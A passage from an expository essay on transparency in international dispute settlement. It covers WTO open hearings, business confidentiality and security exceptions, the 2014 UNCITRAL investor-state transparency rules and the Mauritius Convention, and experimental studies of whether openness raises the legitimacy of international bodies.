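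The Dispute Settlement Understanding, the WTO's rulebook for disputes, favours confidentiality at every stage. A panel's deliberations are confidential, and panels meet in closed session unless they change that procedure after consulting the parties. Written submissions are also confidential, but each party may disclose its own positions to the public. On appeals, the text reads, "The proceedings of the Appellate Body shall be confidential." According to Ehring (2008), in *Public Access to Dispute Settlement Hearings in the World Trade Organization*, most people had believed that opening a hearing would require changing the treaty.

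### The hormones hearing of 2005

The WTO first opened a dispute hearing to the public in 2005, in a case about beef. In 1998 the United States and Canada had won a ruling against the European Union's ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The EU kept the ban, so the WTO let both countries retaliate, and they imposed 100 per cent duties on a range of European goods. In 2003 the EU adopted a new law, which it said complied with the ruling. The United States and Canada kept their duties in place, and the EU brought its own complaint against them.

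On 13 June 2005 all three governments asked the panel to admit the public. The panel agreed on 1 August, in a letter reproduced in the WTO's *Report of the Panel* (2010). The public would watch by closed-circuit television from another room, where every WTO member was guaranteed two seats. Other governments with an interest in a dispute can join it as third parties. Some third parties in the hormones case did not want the public to watch, so the panel kept its session with the third parties closed.

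The hearing began on 12 September. Canada's ambassador, quoted by the WTO (2005), said closed hearings left people "to imagine the worst of the process". The American delegate said his country had proposed open meetings in every panel case it had taken part in.

The WTO set aside 400 seats for the public in the Hormones dispute, according to *Information on Open Panel Meetings in WTO Hormones Dispute* (2005), a notice from the office of the US Trade Representative. But Stephens, in *Open Dispute Hearing at WTO Reflects U.S. Transparency Effort*, counts just over 200 registrations for the panel and appeal hearings in the case. By early 2013, just over 350 people had registered for at least one WTO hearing, so all the later cases had drawn only about 150 newcomers.

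The WTO is partly responsible for the low attendance. The panel had promised to consider broadcasting its second meeting on the internet, but fourteen years later a blog post, *Transparency in WTO Disputes*, objected that people still had to travel to Geneva to watch an "open" hearing. It called for transcripts or for webcasts, which the Kyoto enforcement branch had used in 2008.

### How the Appellate Body read "confidential"

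The hormones case reached the Appellate Body in 2008, and that June the three governments asked it to open its hearing too. Brazil, China, India and Mexico objected as third parties. The judges held a separate hearing on the question and ruled on 10 July. Their ruling is annexed to the WTO Appellate Body's report on the case, *United States* (2008).

The Appellate Body first agreed with the objectors that the word "proceedings" covers the whole appeal, from the first filing to the final report, and so includes the hearing. The EU and the United States had argued that it meant only the judges' internal work.

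They then denied that this confidentiality was absolute. Nothing in the Understanding prevents a party from disclosing its own positions, and everyone in the case except India accepted that this includes oral statements. Another provision requires governments to protect any information a member has designated as confidential, which would be unnecessary if every part of an appeal were already secret. The Appellate Body's published reports also regularly quote what parties say at hearings.

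If confidentiality is not absolute, someone must be able to waive it. The judges reasoned that the rule protects separate relationships, one between the main parties and the judges and another between the third parties and the judges. The main parties could therefore waive confidentiality for their own statements but not for a third party's, and a third party could not insist on it for the main parties' statements. Some confidentiality, including that of the deliberations, cannot be waived because it protects the judges' independence.

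Finally, the Appellate Body reasoned that it could decide how to run appeal hearings because the Understanding does not mention them and it had created them through its own working procedures. Openness could harm neither the third parties nor the integrity of the appeal. The Appellate Body found no specific interest of the objectors that a broadcast would damage.

The hearing took place on 28 and 29 July, and 80 people registered to watch. Viewers could follow the main parties and the four third parties that had agreed to be seen: Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Taiwan. The broadcast left out everything that Brazil, China, India and Mexico said.

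### Did it need a treaty amendment?

Brazil had argued that a party's right to publish its own statements cannot release the Appellate Body from its own duty of confidentiality. If two litigants could set aside one multilateral rule by consent, they could set aside others. Brazil and India also pointed out that the members were still negotiating about openness, and argued that the decision therefore belonged to all of them. Brazil accused the three governments of using the "back door".

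The ruling answers the concern about consent fairly well, because it lets parties waive only a protection that exists for their benefit. It is less convincing on the judges' questions, which viewers also heard. These are not a party's statements of its position, so the ruling has to rely on the Appellate Body's control over its own procedure, which is an awkward basis for relaxing a rule that binds the Appellate Body.

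In the American request, USTR (2008) cited an earlier joint hearing on two complaints, which Mexico had attended in full although it was a third party in only one. The EU added that a strictly confidential hearing would have to exclude even the parties. The objectors' reading therefore led to an absurd result, and the Appellate Body had never followed it.

The argument about who should decide is harder to dismiss, but waiting for an amendment would have let any member veto open hearings in other members' disputes. By 2019 the members still had not written open hearings into the rules. The ruling also left objectors free to keep hearings closed in their own cases.

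At a WTO meeting in July 2019, the United States defended open hearings by citing the 2008 ruling, itself an example of judicial creativity. At the same meeting, it refused to fill vacancies on the Appellate Body, which it accused of overreaching.

### Who opens hearings and who refuses

By June 2008, eight panels had agreed to open their meetings, and Ehring reported that more than a quarter of current disputes had public hearings. He called the change irreversible and expected it to spread. At a meeting in July 2019, the United States (2019) counted at least 22 panels, 16 appeals and six arbitrations with open meetings, out of nearly 600 disputes since 1995.

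That comparison makes openness look rarer than it is, since most disputes never reach a hearing. According to Kucik and Pelc (2015), in *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, 63 per cent end before a panel ruling. If that rate held for all 600 disputes, about 220 reached a ruling, and the 22 open panels are about a tenth of those. The share since 2005 must be higher, because no earlier hearing was open, but Ehring's trend still did not continue.

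Hearings stay closed mainly because both sides have to agree to open them. The United States had proposed open meetings in at least 17 disputes with China, nine each with India and Mexico, six with South Korea and three each with Indonesia and Turkey. All of them declined every time, except that Mexico accepted in a case it brought alongside Canada. Brazil and Russia had also refused. Some panels would not let the United States broadcast its own statements when the other side objected. Those panels' decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that each party controls the confidentiality of its own statements, although the 2008 ruling dealt only with a joint request.

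China defended its position at the same meeting by arguing that an audience may draw judges' attention from the substance of an argument to how it will look to outsiders (JD Supra, 2019). The United States replied that no observer had misbehaved and that the participants had remained professional. That answers a fear of disorder, but not China's concern about what judges pay attention to, which is much harder to observe. The United States had a better point when it noted that Brazil, South Korea, Mexico and Vietnam had all signed regional trade agreements that require open hearings, public submissions or both.

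The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, and its last member's term ended in 2020. The United States was still declining to support new appointments in April 2026, according to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026). Some members have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead, under a scheme called the MPIA. It borrows most of the old appeal procedures, so the 2008 reading of "confidential" presumably still applies there. Governments still use the dispute system. They began 13 disputes in 2025, up from ten the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026), and *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) reports that this was the highest number in six years.

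The number of hearings opened since 2019 is harder to establish. USTR's *Opportunities to View Dispute Settlement Hearings*, a list still online in April 2026, names 17 open WTO hearings, none in a dispute that began after 2017. But the list also omits steel cases that the United States had counted as open in 2019, so the absence of later disputes does not prove that openings stopped. The list does include four hearings under the North American trade agreement that took effect in 2020, whose members agreed in advance to open hearings.

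### Business secrets in an open case

The hormones case file contained no confidential business information, as USTR noted in its request, so the first open hearings did not test whether an open hearing can protect company data. Subsidy disputes often depend on such data, and panels in those cases usually adopt special procedures at the start. The party that supplies a document marks the confidential parts and provides a second version without them. Only approved people may read the full version, and they may not work for a competing firm.

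In the disputes over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, which began in 2004, the EU and the United States wanted stronger protection for business information, so the panels created a second tier called highly sensitive business information. It covered material such as the prices a manufacturer had offered to particular airlines. Approved readers could read it only in secure rooms, on computers with no network connection.

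| Material in the aircraft cases | Judges and their staff | Opposing government | Third parties | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arguments | Yes | Yes | Usually | If the party that wrote them agrees |
| Business confidential information | Approved people | Approved officials and advisers | Limited | No |
| Highly sensitive business information | Approved people, in a secure room | A few approved people, in a secure room | No | No |

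A panel may base its conclusions on confidential figures but must replace those figures with blanks in the published report. Readers can follow the reasoning but cannot check, for example, whether a particular loan was cheaper than one a bank would have offered.

The United States and the EU opened meetings to the public at every level of the aircraft disputes. To avoid revealing secrets in a live broadcast, they recorded the statements and checked them before the public saw them. The judges discussed the sensitive figures in closed session. The aircraft cases are therefore better evidence than the hormones case that a whole hearing need not be closed to protect commercial secrets, though both governments wanted openness and had the resources for the extra work.

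### When a government withholds the evidence

These procedures do not help if a government will not hand over its documents. Brazil, the home of the aircraft maker Embraer, faced this problem in a case decided in 1999. It accused Canada of subsidising sales by Embraer's rival, Bombardier, partly through cheap loans from Canada's export credit agency. To prove that a loan was a subsidy, Brazil had to show that its terms were better than the market's, but only Canada had the details of the loans.

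The panel asked Canada for details of one sale to an American airline. Canada refused, arguing that Brazil had to establish a basic case first. It also considered the panel's safeguards for business secrets too weak. Brazil then asked the panel to draw an adverse inference, that is, to conclude that the missing documents would have hurt Canada's case. The panel declined, and Brazil's claim about the loans failed.

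On appeal, the Appellate Body held that governments have a duty to answer a panel's requests for information, and that a panel may draw an adverse inference when they don't. It saw the inference as ordinary reasoning from the facts, including the refusal, and not as a punishment. The judges said they might well have drawn the inference themselves, but they upheld the panel's decision not to, because the choice was within its discretion.

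Canada thus kept its documents and won that part of the case. Brazil had to bring a second complaint, and in 2002 another panel found that some of the agency's financing was a prohibited subsidy. Those findings centred on other sales, so they do not show what the withheld file contained. Still, they suggest that a power to draw inferences will not deter a government from withholding documents if it doubts that the power will be used.

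The WTO's subsidies agreement is firmer when a government complains that subsidies have seriously harmed its interests. A special fact-gathering procedure then applies, and the panel "should" draw adverse inferences from a refusal to cooperate. The wording doesn't set the size of the penalty, whereas Kyoto's conservative adjustments followed a formula. But an inference can also settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether a loan's interest rate was below the market rate.

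### Evidence withheld for national security

A government has a stronger reason to withhold information when national security is involved. Under the WTO's main agreement on goods, a member does not have to supply any information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Another clause lets members restrict trade to protect those interests in wartime or in another "emergency in international relations". A government can therefore cite security both to justify a trade barrier and to withhold the evidence for it.

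A panel first reviewed a measure defended on national security grounds in a dispute decided in April 2019. Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking its goods from crossing Russian territory to reach Central Asia. Russia argued that the panel had no right to review a security measure, and would not describe the emergency in detail. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. It did not demand secret evidence or penalize Russia for withholding details. It relied on public facts, including United Nations resolutions about the conflict and the sanctions that other countries had imposed, and ruled for Russia.

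In 2020 another panel used the same approach to reject part of a security defence. Saudi Arabia had cut all relations with Qatar, and the panel accepted that this was an emergency that could explain why a Qatari broadcaster had been unable to hire Saudi lawyers. But the panel found, without needing to read classified documents, that the emergency had no plausible connection to Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate channel that was stealing the broadcaster's programmes.

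The approach works when everyone can see the danger, as with a war or a break in diplomatic relations. It would not help a government whose only evidence of a threat comes from its intelligence service. The WTO has no channel for intelligence like the one Carnegie and Carson recommend, so a panel would have to take that government's word or rule against it.

The United States rejects panel review of national security claims altogether. In December 2022, panels ruled against its claim that its steel and aluminium tariffs were security measures. It appealed to the Appellate Body, which no longer had any members, and this kept the rulings from taking effect. The problem is likely to return, since MLex reports that the WTO's latest annual report describes growing use of the security exceptions.

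### Who pays for a private settlement

Hearings matter only in disputes that get that far. In the others, the two governments settle or the complainant gives up, and outsiders rarely learn the exact terms of a settlement. Privacy helps governments compromise. Earlier research cited by Kucik and Pelc found that the odds of a settlement fall by more than half when third parties join a dispute, apparently because negotiators act tougher in front of an audience.

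Kucik and Pelc asked whether these deals harm other countries. A country might settle a complaint about its import rules by quietly giving the complainant's exports more access to its market. WTO rules generally require it to treat all members alike, but other governments cannot easily challenge a deal they cannot see.

The researchers collected trade data for 242 disputes over goods that began between 1995 and 2011, covering 260 complainants, 650 third parties and 6,800 cases of a country that traded with the defendant but took no part in the dispute. They measured how much of the disputed products the defendant imported from each country in each of the five years after the dispute ended. They controlled for the two countries' previous trade and the size of their economies. They also compared countries within the same dispute, so that differences between disputes would not distort the result.

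Complainants gained significantly more trade than other members did after early private settlements, but had no such advantage after a published ruling. Having third parties in the private talks also reduced the advantage, even though those governments had presumably joined to protect their own interests.

FORRT's *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* reports that a 2022 rerun of the original data and code reproduced most of the seven claims examined, but it lists the attempt as failed because one key coefficient came out at 0.0516, just below the lowest acceptable value of 0.053.

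Rerunning the analysis cannot show that privacy caused the difference. Governments choose which disputes to settle, and a complainant may be most willing to settle when it can get a deal that suits its own exporters. Comparing countries within the same dispute reduces this problem, but disputes that settle early might have favoured the complainant anyway. The complainant's advantage shrank when other governments were present as third parties, which makes privacy a more likely cause, although those governments also choose which disputes to join.

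Nearly all the panels in the study met in private, so open hearings cannot explain the result. The difference after a ruling was that everyone could read the facts and the findings. Kucik and Pelc cite the hormones dispute as one in which outsiders could recognise a discriminatory deal because a panel had already established the facts. They therefore propose that governments continue to negotiate in private but that the settlement terms be subject to outside review, on the model of antitrust law.

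## Transparency rules for disputes between investors and states, from 2014

At the World Trade Organization, only governments can bring a case. Most investment treaties also allow investor-state arbitration, in which a foreign company brings a claim against the government of a country where it has invested. The claim usually goes to three arbitrators, whom the two sides help to choose. If they find that the government broke the treaty, for instance by seizing a mine, they can order it to pay compensation.

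Investors have brought 1,401 arbitration cases against states, including 58 in 2024, according to *Recent trends in investor–State arbitration cases* (2025) by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development agency. They claimed at least $100 million in about 60 per cent of all cases.

Governments took the procedure from commercial arbitration, where the two firms in a dispute usually want privacy. According to *Submissions UNCITRAL Working Group II Arbitration and Conciliation*, by CCSI, a research centre at Columbia University, the rules that tribunals commonly used allowed a case to stay secret from start to finish. But investors were also challenging environmental rules and water policy, so taxpayers could end up paying for a challenge to a law without knowing about it.

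### From the North American agreement to the 2014 rules

In 2000 a tribunal ruled for Metalclad, an American company that blamed Mexican environmental laws for damaging its investment. The case was not secret, but it galvanised many campaigners, who feared that such tribunals would encroach on national sovereignty. On 31 July 2001 the United States, Canada and Mexico issued an interpretation of their free trade agreement that let either side in a case disclose its outcome without the other's consent (Hafner-Burton, Steinert-Threlkeld and Victor, 2016, *Predictability Versus Flexibility*). Canada and the United States said in 2003 that they would agree to open hearings, and Mexico followed in 2004.

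The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) began work on wider rules in 2010 and adopted them in July 2013. They took effect on 1 April 2014.

When a case begins under these rules, UNCITRAL publishes the names of the two sides, the economic sector and the treaty involved in its online registry. It later adds the claim, the defence and other written arguments, any hearing transcripts, and the tribunal's orders, decisions and award. Anyone can ask for witness statements and expert reports. Exhibits are published only if the tribunal decides to release them.

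Article 6 of the rules (UNCITRAL, 2013) makes hearings public. The two sides cannot veto this even jointly, as the legal blog Conflict of Laws points out. At the WTO, either government can keep a hearing closed by refusing consent. The tribunal in an investor-state dispute must close any part of a hearing that would reveal protected information, and it can close more of the hearing if public access proves impractical.

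A campaign group or local community can ask to send the tribunal a written submission, but must disclose who paid for it. The tribunal considers whether the group has a significant interest in the case and whether its submission would help. The tribunal must let the treaty's other governments make submissions on what the treaty means, though it does not have to agree with them. Unlike a resident under the Aarhus Convention, none of these groups or governments can start a case.

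### Who decides what stays secret

The rules protect confidential business information, information covered by protections in the treaty or the applicable national law, and information whose release would impede law enforcement. A tribunal can also withhold material if publishing it could make evidence harder to collect or lead to witnesses, lawyers or arbitrators being intimidated, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *UNCITRAL unveils new transparency rules* (2013).

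The tribunal decides each confidentiality claim after consulting both sides. For example, a mining company suing over a refused permit might voluntarily file a study as evidence and ask, by the tribunal's deadline, to black out the study's cost figures and pollution forecasts. If the tribunal accepts that the costs are confidential but wants the forecasts published, Article 7 lets the company withdraw all or part of the study from the record (UNCITRAL, 2013). The company can then keep the forecasts secret, but it cannot rely on them as evidence.

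The exception for information protected by national law is probably the widest of these. A government's own information stays secret if its own law protects it, so a country with a broader secrecy law can withhold more. The Aarhus committee rejected Slovakia's blanket secrecy law, but the UNCITRAL rules give arbitrators no comparable standard for judging a national law.

The government being sued decides for itself whether to withhold information on security grounds, because nothing in the rules requires it to publish information whose disclosure "it considers to be contrary to its essential security interests". Unlike the security clause that WTO panels have reviewed, this exception does not require an emergency whose existence outsiders can check. A tribunal might still object to a claim made in obvious bad faith, but the rules provide no test for bad faith.

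This gives governments an advantage over companies. If the government in the mining case files a map of a nearby army base, it can keep the map from the public without withdrawing it from the record. But the exception covers only publication, so it does not by itself let a government hide evidence from the arbitrators. *Transparency in International Investment Arbitration* (2015), a guide to the rules, says that article 7 does not settle whether a government must show the map to the arbitrators and the company, which is a question of evidence.

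### Treaties made before April 2014

The transparency rules apply automatically only if governments concluded the investment treaty on or after 1 April 2014 and the investor sues under UNCITRAL's arbitration rules. Even then, the governments can opt out when they write the treaty. Under older treaties, the transparency rules apply only by agreement.

Most investment treaties predate the 2014 rules, and most investors use a different forum, the World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). Hafner-Burton and colleagues estimate that ICSID has handled more than 60 per cent of investor-state arbitrations.

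The Mauritius Convention, which opened for signature in Port Louis in March 2015, was meant to fill both gaps. It extends the 2014 rules to older treaties, whichever arbitration rules the investor uses. The table shows how the convention works when nobody has made a reservation.

| Government being sued | Investor's home state | Do the 2014 rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Has joined | Has joined | Yes |
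| Has joined | Has not joined | If the investor agrees |
| Has not joined | Either | Only by separate agreement |

The second row amounts to a standing offer to investors. A government can use a reservation to withdraw that offer, or to exclude a named treaty or cases against it under a particular set of arbitration rules other than UNCITRAL's. The *United Nations Convention on Transparency in Treaty-based Investor-State Arbitration* (2025), as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, lets a government add these reservations after joining. But they take 12 months to come into effect and do not apply to cases that have already begun, so a government cannot use them to keep an embarrassing claim confidential once the case is under way.

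The convention took effect in October 2017, after three ratifications. A status table from UNCITRAL (2026), dated 1 September, lists ten parties: Australia, Benin, Bolivia, Cameroon, Canada, the European Union, Gambia, Iraq, Mauritius and Switzerland. Another 15 countries have signed without ratifying, including France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the eight countries that signed on the first day, only Canada and Mauritius have ratified.

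Automatic coverage grows slowly because both governments in a bilateral treaty have to join. GroJIL's *The Mauritius Convention's Entry Into Force* (2017) estimated that if every signatory ratified, the convention would automatically cover 26 of the 2,369 bilateral investment treaties then in force, or 1.1 per cent. The nine states that have joined can form only 36 pairs, and many of those pairs have no investment treaty. These figures leave out cases in which an investor accepts the standing offer, so the convention could apply more widely.

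### What the European Union's membership adds

The European Union approved the convention on 25 September 2025, and its membership took effect on 25 March 2026. Membership could matter in practice because the EU had joined the Energy Charter Treaty of the 1990s, which protects energy investments, in its own right. GroJIL overlooked that treaty when it predicted that membership would be little more than ceremonial because the EU had signed no investment treaties before April 2014. The EU left the treaty in June 2025, but existing investments keep their protection for 20 years, so investors can still sue.

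If a Swiss energy company now brings a claim against the EU over an EU measure, the 2014 rules apply automatically. A company from a country outside the convention can choose to accept them.

The EU sometimes takes over the defence of a case an investor began against a member state. Its reservation, published in Overheid.nl's *Convention on Transparency in Treaty-based Investor-State Arbitration*, excludes such Energy Charter cases unless the member state has joined the convention or agrees to openness. Eight member states have signed, but none had ratified by September 2026, so for now the reservation covers all of them.

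The EU's membership also does not open cases under its members' own older treaties to the public. It does not make a German company's claim against Canada automatically public either, because the investor's home state must itself have joined. The company would still have to accept Canada's standing offer.

### How often the rules have applied

The first known use of the rules came in a case that Iberdrola, a Spanish power company, brought against Bolivia, which the law firm HSF Kramer's page *UNCITRAL rules on transparency* dates to October 2015. No treaty required the two sides to use the rules. They agreed to do so and later settled the case, according to the registry entry in UNCITRAL's *Agreement of the parties*.

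The total since then is hard to establish. UNCITRAL's *Transparency Registry* describes the database but does not give the number of cases under the rules. Counting the database's entries would overstate that number because they include cases that have a different registry, and Canada proposed adding files from claims against it under the North American agreement. The registry depends entirely on voluntary contributions. The EU and Germany are paying for it until the end of 2027, although Germany has not ratified the convention.

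States can also write transparency provisions into new investment treaties. UNCITRAL (2026) reports that recent agreements between Canada and the United Arab Emirates, and between Japan and Zambia, include them. In the long run, these provisions may matter more than a few extra ratifications, but only once investors bring claims under the new treaties.

### When the two sides choose secrecy

Hafner-Burton, Victor (who also studied the ozone committee) and colleagues examined which outcomes stay secret when the two sides can choose. They collected the cases filed at ICSID from January 1972 to April 2012. ICSID announced each case and the parties involved, but either side could insist on keeping the award secret, a decision usually made before anyone knew who would win. The researchers counted a case as secret if no official source had released the full award or the settlement terms, which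 was true of about two-fifths of the 246 concluded cases.

They then used a logit model, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to separate the influence of several factors. They controlled for the countries' wealth and political systems and for laws against bribery, among other things. Because some cases have several claimants, the main model has 339 observations.

Disputes over mines, oil and gas, power supply and transport were more likely to stay secret. In the main model, their estimated odds of secrecy were about 2.3 times those of disputes over other investments. The researchers think this is because the two sides have to keep working together for decades and may need a compromise that neither could defend in public. They also acknowledge that the parties may have more to hide, since long relationships with regulators can lead to corruption.

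A leaked case from Bangladesh fits the first explanation. Chevron, an American oil company, challenged a 4 per cent fee that the state gas monopoly charged for moving its gas. Chevron lost, and the local press reported the result in 2010 even though the award was officially secret. During the case, the monopoly approved a $53 million Chevron project. The two sides were therefore able to keep doing business while they fought in private, but one case cannot establish that they needed privacy to do so.

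Secrecy was also more likely when a government had publicly lost earlier cases. For an average government, the model predicts secrecy in under 14 per cent of cases with no earlier public losses, over 60 per cent after two losses, and nearly 100 per cent after four. The last figure is doubtful because the prediction holds a government's total number of public cases at the average while its losses rise. A government with four public losses must have had at least four public cases, which is probably well above average. By the model's estimates, an extra public case that ends in a loss raises the odds of secrecy by about half, which is still a substantial effect. Losses also predicted secrecy when the researchers left the total number of public cases out of the model.

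The study found no fall in secrecy after reformers began pressing for openness. The predicted chance of secrecy was about 35 per cent for cases filed from 1995 and 50 per cent for those filed after 2005. Wolters Kluwer's *The Social Cost of Secrecy in International Investment Arbitration* describes later work by two of the same researchers and a colleague, and reports a noticeable rise in secrecy after ICSID's 2006 reforms. Governments and investors may have had more to hide as the claims became more sensitive, so the reforms did not necessarily cause the rise.

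These data end before 2014, so they cannot test the UNCITRAL rules, but they help in judging how much the rules could achieve. Settlements made up 64 per cent of the secret cases, and the 2014 rules do not require the two sides to publish a private settlement unless the tribunal records it as an award. The public would see the claim and the defence but might still not learn the price of the settlement. ICSID has changed its own rules since the study, and from July 2022 it treats each side as agreeing to publish the award unless that side objects within 60 days.

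### Why so few governments ratified

Simson (2017) noted in *UN Arbitration Transparency Pact Still Faces Many Holdouts* that only three states had ratified the convention, despite the wide belief that transparency is key to the legitimacy of investment arbitration. Inertia may be part of the explanation. The Obama administration sent the convention to the US Senate in December 2016, and the Senate referred it to a committee (US Congress, *United Nations Convention on Transparency in Treaty-Based Investor-State Arbitration*, 2016). Almost ten years later, the United States still had not ratified it, even though it had long supported open hearings at the WTO.

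The convention also offers little to a government that joins early. If few others have joined, the convention's main effect is to let foreign investors decide whether cases against that government will be public. The government's own companies gain no automatic right to openness when they sue a country that has not joined. A government that wants openness can get much of it by writing it into new treaties or agreeing to it case by case.

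A government that expects to lose a future case has a reason not to commit itself to transparency. It can support transparency in a UN meeting without giving anything up, but if it ratifies, it gives up the option of secrecy before it knows which cases will come. The ICSID findings suggest that governments value that option most after they have publicly lost a case.

Worry about a few sensitive treaties is a weaker explanation for staying out, because a government could join and exclude those treaties by name. Only one of the ten parties, the EU, has made a reservation. Governments with strong doubts seem to have stayed out altogether, although the membership list doesn't show whether a government objects or just never got around to ratifying.

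## Tests of whether openness makes international bodies more legitimate

Supporters of the Mauritius Convention expected open hearings and published files to make investment arbitration more legitimate. Political scientists have tested similar expectations, but their tests measure only perceived legitimacy. In most, researchers tell members of the public that a body is open or secretive and ask what they think of it.

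### What the theories predict for a committee

Buchanan and Keohane set three basic conditions for a legitimate institution. It must not persist in serious injustice, it must not do much worse than a practical alternative, and its conduct must roughly match its own rules and stated goals. Because outsiders struggle to check these conditions, they presume that an institution does not meet them if it persistently withholds information. They compare such an institution to a used-car dealer who gives a buyer good reason to suspect a fault by refusing to let a mechanic examine the car.

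They also expect openness to change how officials behave. Campaign groups and experts each hold pieces of information about an institution, and its officials cannot predict when somebody will put them together. Officials therefore have a reason to avoid embarrassing conduct even in meetings that nobody is watching.

The theory that openness makes international bodies more legitimate predicts that well-informed outsiders will trust a compliance committee more if it publishes its rules, evidence and reasons, and that its members will take more care over their findings. Both effects depend on outsiders reading what the committee publishes. Victor found that hardly anyone followed the committee's public reports in the ozone regime's early years, so committee members had little to fear from them.

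The political scientist David Stasavage put the opposing case in *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004). He accepts that open negotiations make it easier to hold officials to account, but he uses game theory to examine their drawbacks. Negotiators with an audience at home have a reason to demand more than they expect to get, to show that they are fighting for their side. This posturing makes the talks more likely to fail.

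*Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In its model, some negotiators are better than others at judging what the other side will accept, and the people who sent them cannot tell who is skilled. If those people can watch the talks, an unskilled negotiator bargains aggressively to look skilled, which causes delay and disagreement. If the talks are private, the people who sent the negotiator see only the final deal, so the negotiator gains less from bargaining aggressively.

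These models predict that a government's delegates will admit less to a compliance committee if the hearing is open. Arland, the invented country with too much solvent pollution, might want three years to fix the problem while the committee wants it fixed in one, though both would accept two. With journalists in the room, both sides may refuse to compromise, Arland's delegate to avoid looking weak at home and the committee's members to avoid looking soft.

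The prediction is strongest where the committee needs the government's agreement, as when they work out a recovery plan, and weaker where the committee can reach a finding alone. For example, the Kyoto enforcement branch could suspend Greece whether or not Greek officials postured. The models also assume that negotiators answer to somebody at home, which fits the government representatives on the ozone committee better than the individual experts on the Aarhus committee.

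Openness could also make committee members less candid with each other. Stasavage and a co-author studied transcripts from the committee that sets US interest rates and found that members voiced less dissent after their discussions became more open. Later research on the same committee was more favourable to openness. This evidence concerns deliberations, which even the Aarhus and Kyoto committees keep closed, so it does not count against open hearings.

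Another worry is that an open meeting becomes a performance while the real discussion moves elsewhere. *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining* (Agranov and Tergiman) found some support for this in a laboratory. Players competing with each other used private messages to seek favours from whoever held power. When every message had to be public, they competed less and ended up with more equal shares. A committee that opens its hearings cannot also make the private conversations outside them public, so it may get the back-room deals without the fairer outcomes. Still, the result suggests that privacy can favour the players with the most to offer, which efficiency models do not consider.

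Buchanan and Keohane respond to Stasavage by making their presumption of openness strong but not absolute. They argue that deeper public discussion can correct the harm openness does, whereas the public has no democratic remedy for decisions officials make in secret. This is a good reason to prefer openness when the harm is a bad argument or a theatrical speech, but not when the harm is irreversible, such as the release of a manufacturing process.

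### Publishing reasons and opening the discussion

Some of the most useful experiments for treaty committees come from other settings. *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2011) studied decisions in schools. Participants read short descriptions of how representatives had reached a decision that affected everyday life, and the descriptions varied in how much of the process was visible. Participants then said whether they accepted the way the representatives had decided.

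People were more willing to accept the process when they could see the reasoning behind the decision, even if they could not see the discussion itself. Representatives who met behind closed doors and then carefully explained their decision gained significantly in legitimacy. Showing people the whole discussion increased legitimacy further only when the representatives argued respectfully and rationally. De Fine Licht and colleagues call the usual belief in a simple positive link between transparency and legitimacy "rather naïve".

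The political theorist Jane Mansbridge recommends "transparency in rationale", in which decision-makers explain their procedures, their reasons and the facts behind them without opening every meeting (IBM Center for The Business of Government, 2014). The Center also describes a later experiment in which Jenny de Fine Licht asked 1,032 participants about full openness and about explanations given afterwards, in different policy areas. In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, de Fine Licht (2014) argues that openness is less effective when a decision trades human life or well-being against something else.

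Compliance committees sometimes face such trade-offs. Israel told the ozone committee that its hospitals depended on old cooling systems that used a restricted refrigerant. If the committee publicly discussed how much ozone damage to accept to keep hospitals cool, some listeners might object to the comparison, even if the conclusion were sensible.

Publishing reasons therefore has stronger experimental support than opening discussion to the public. Most of the committees described so far already publish reasons, in varying detail. But the school experiments tested the effect of opening the decision-makers' own discussion, which resembles a committee's deliberations more than its hearings. At a hearing, the public watches a government answer an accusation. An open hearing might earn trust by showing people that both sides had their say, and the school experiments do not rule this out.

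### Telling people that the United Nations meets in public

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) is the largest direct comparison of openness with other qualities as sources of legitimacy. Between September and November 2016, YouGov surveyed nearly 1,600 people in Germany and about 1,400 each in the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. The survey covered the UN's work on military conflict and on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble.

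The researchers randomly assigned people to groups. One group read a sentence about openness, for example that the UN "holds its meetings about military conflicts in public". Other groups read about another positive quality, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. Random assignment made the groups alike on average, so differences in confidence probably came from the sentences.

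| What people read about | Average rise in confidence (points) | Clear effect for the IMF? | Clear effect for the UN on conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 | Yes | Yes |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.460 | Yes | No |
| Transparent decision-making | 0.425 | Yes | Yes |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 | Yes | No |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.368 | Yes | No |
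| Equal say in decisions | 0.256 | No | No |

Openness raised confidence by just under half a point, about as much as efficiency or good results did. It raised confidence more than an equal say did. But the researchers compared each group with the control group rather than with each other, so small gaps in the ranking mean little. These figures give some reason to doubt Bodansky's view that transparency is a fairly weak source of legitimacy, at least as a claim about what the public believes.

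For the UN's climate work, none of the six sentences had a statistically clear effect. The sample for each organisation was smaller than the combined sample, so the survey may have missed a modest effect of openness. This is still the least encouraging result for environmental committees, and Dellmuth and colleagues offer several explanations with different implications.

One explanation is that people expect less openness from a body with little authority. The UN climate body has much less power to bind governments than the IMF does. If this is right, openness should matter more for a committee that can impose penalties, like Kyoto's enforcement branch, than for one that only makes recommendations. Another is that people already approve of the UN's climate work because they approve of its purpose, so good procedure adds little. In that case, even a powerful environmental committee would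 gain little by being more open. The survey also took place less than a year after governments signed the Paris Agreement, when many people may already have made up their minds.

Stockholm University's project summary, *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations*, concludes that people's attitudes to climate organisations probably depend on their prior views and on cultural conflict, so institutional reform is unlikely to improve those attitudes.

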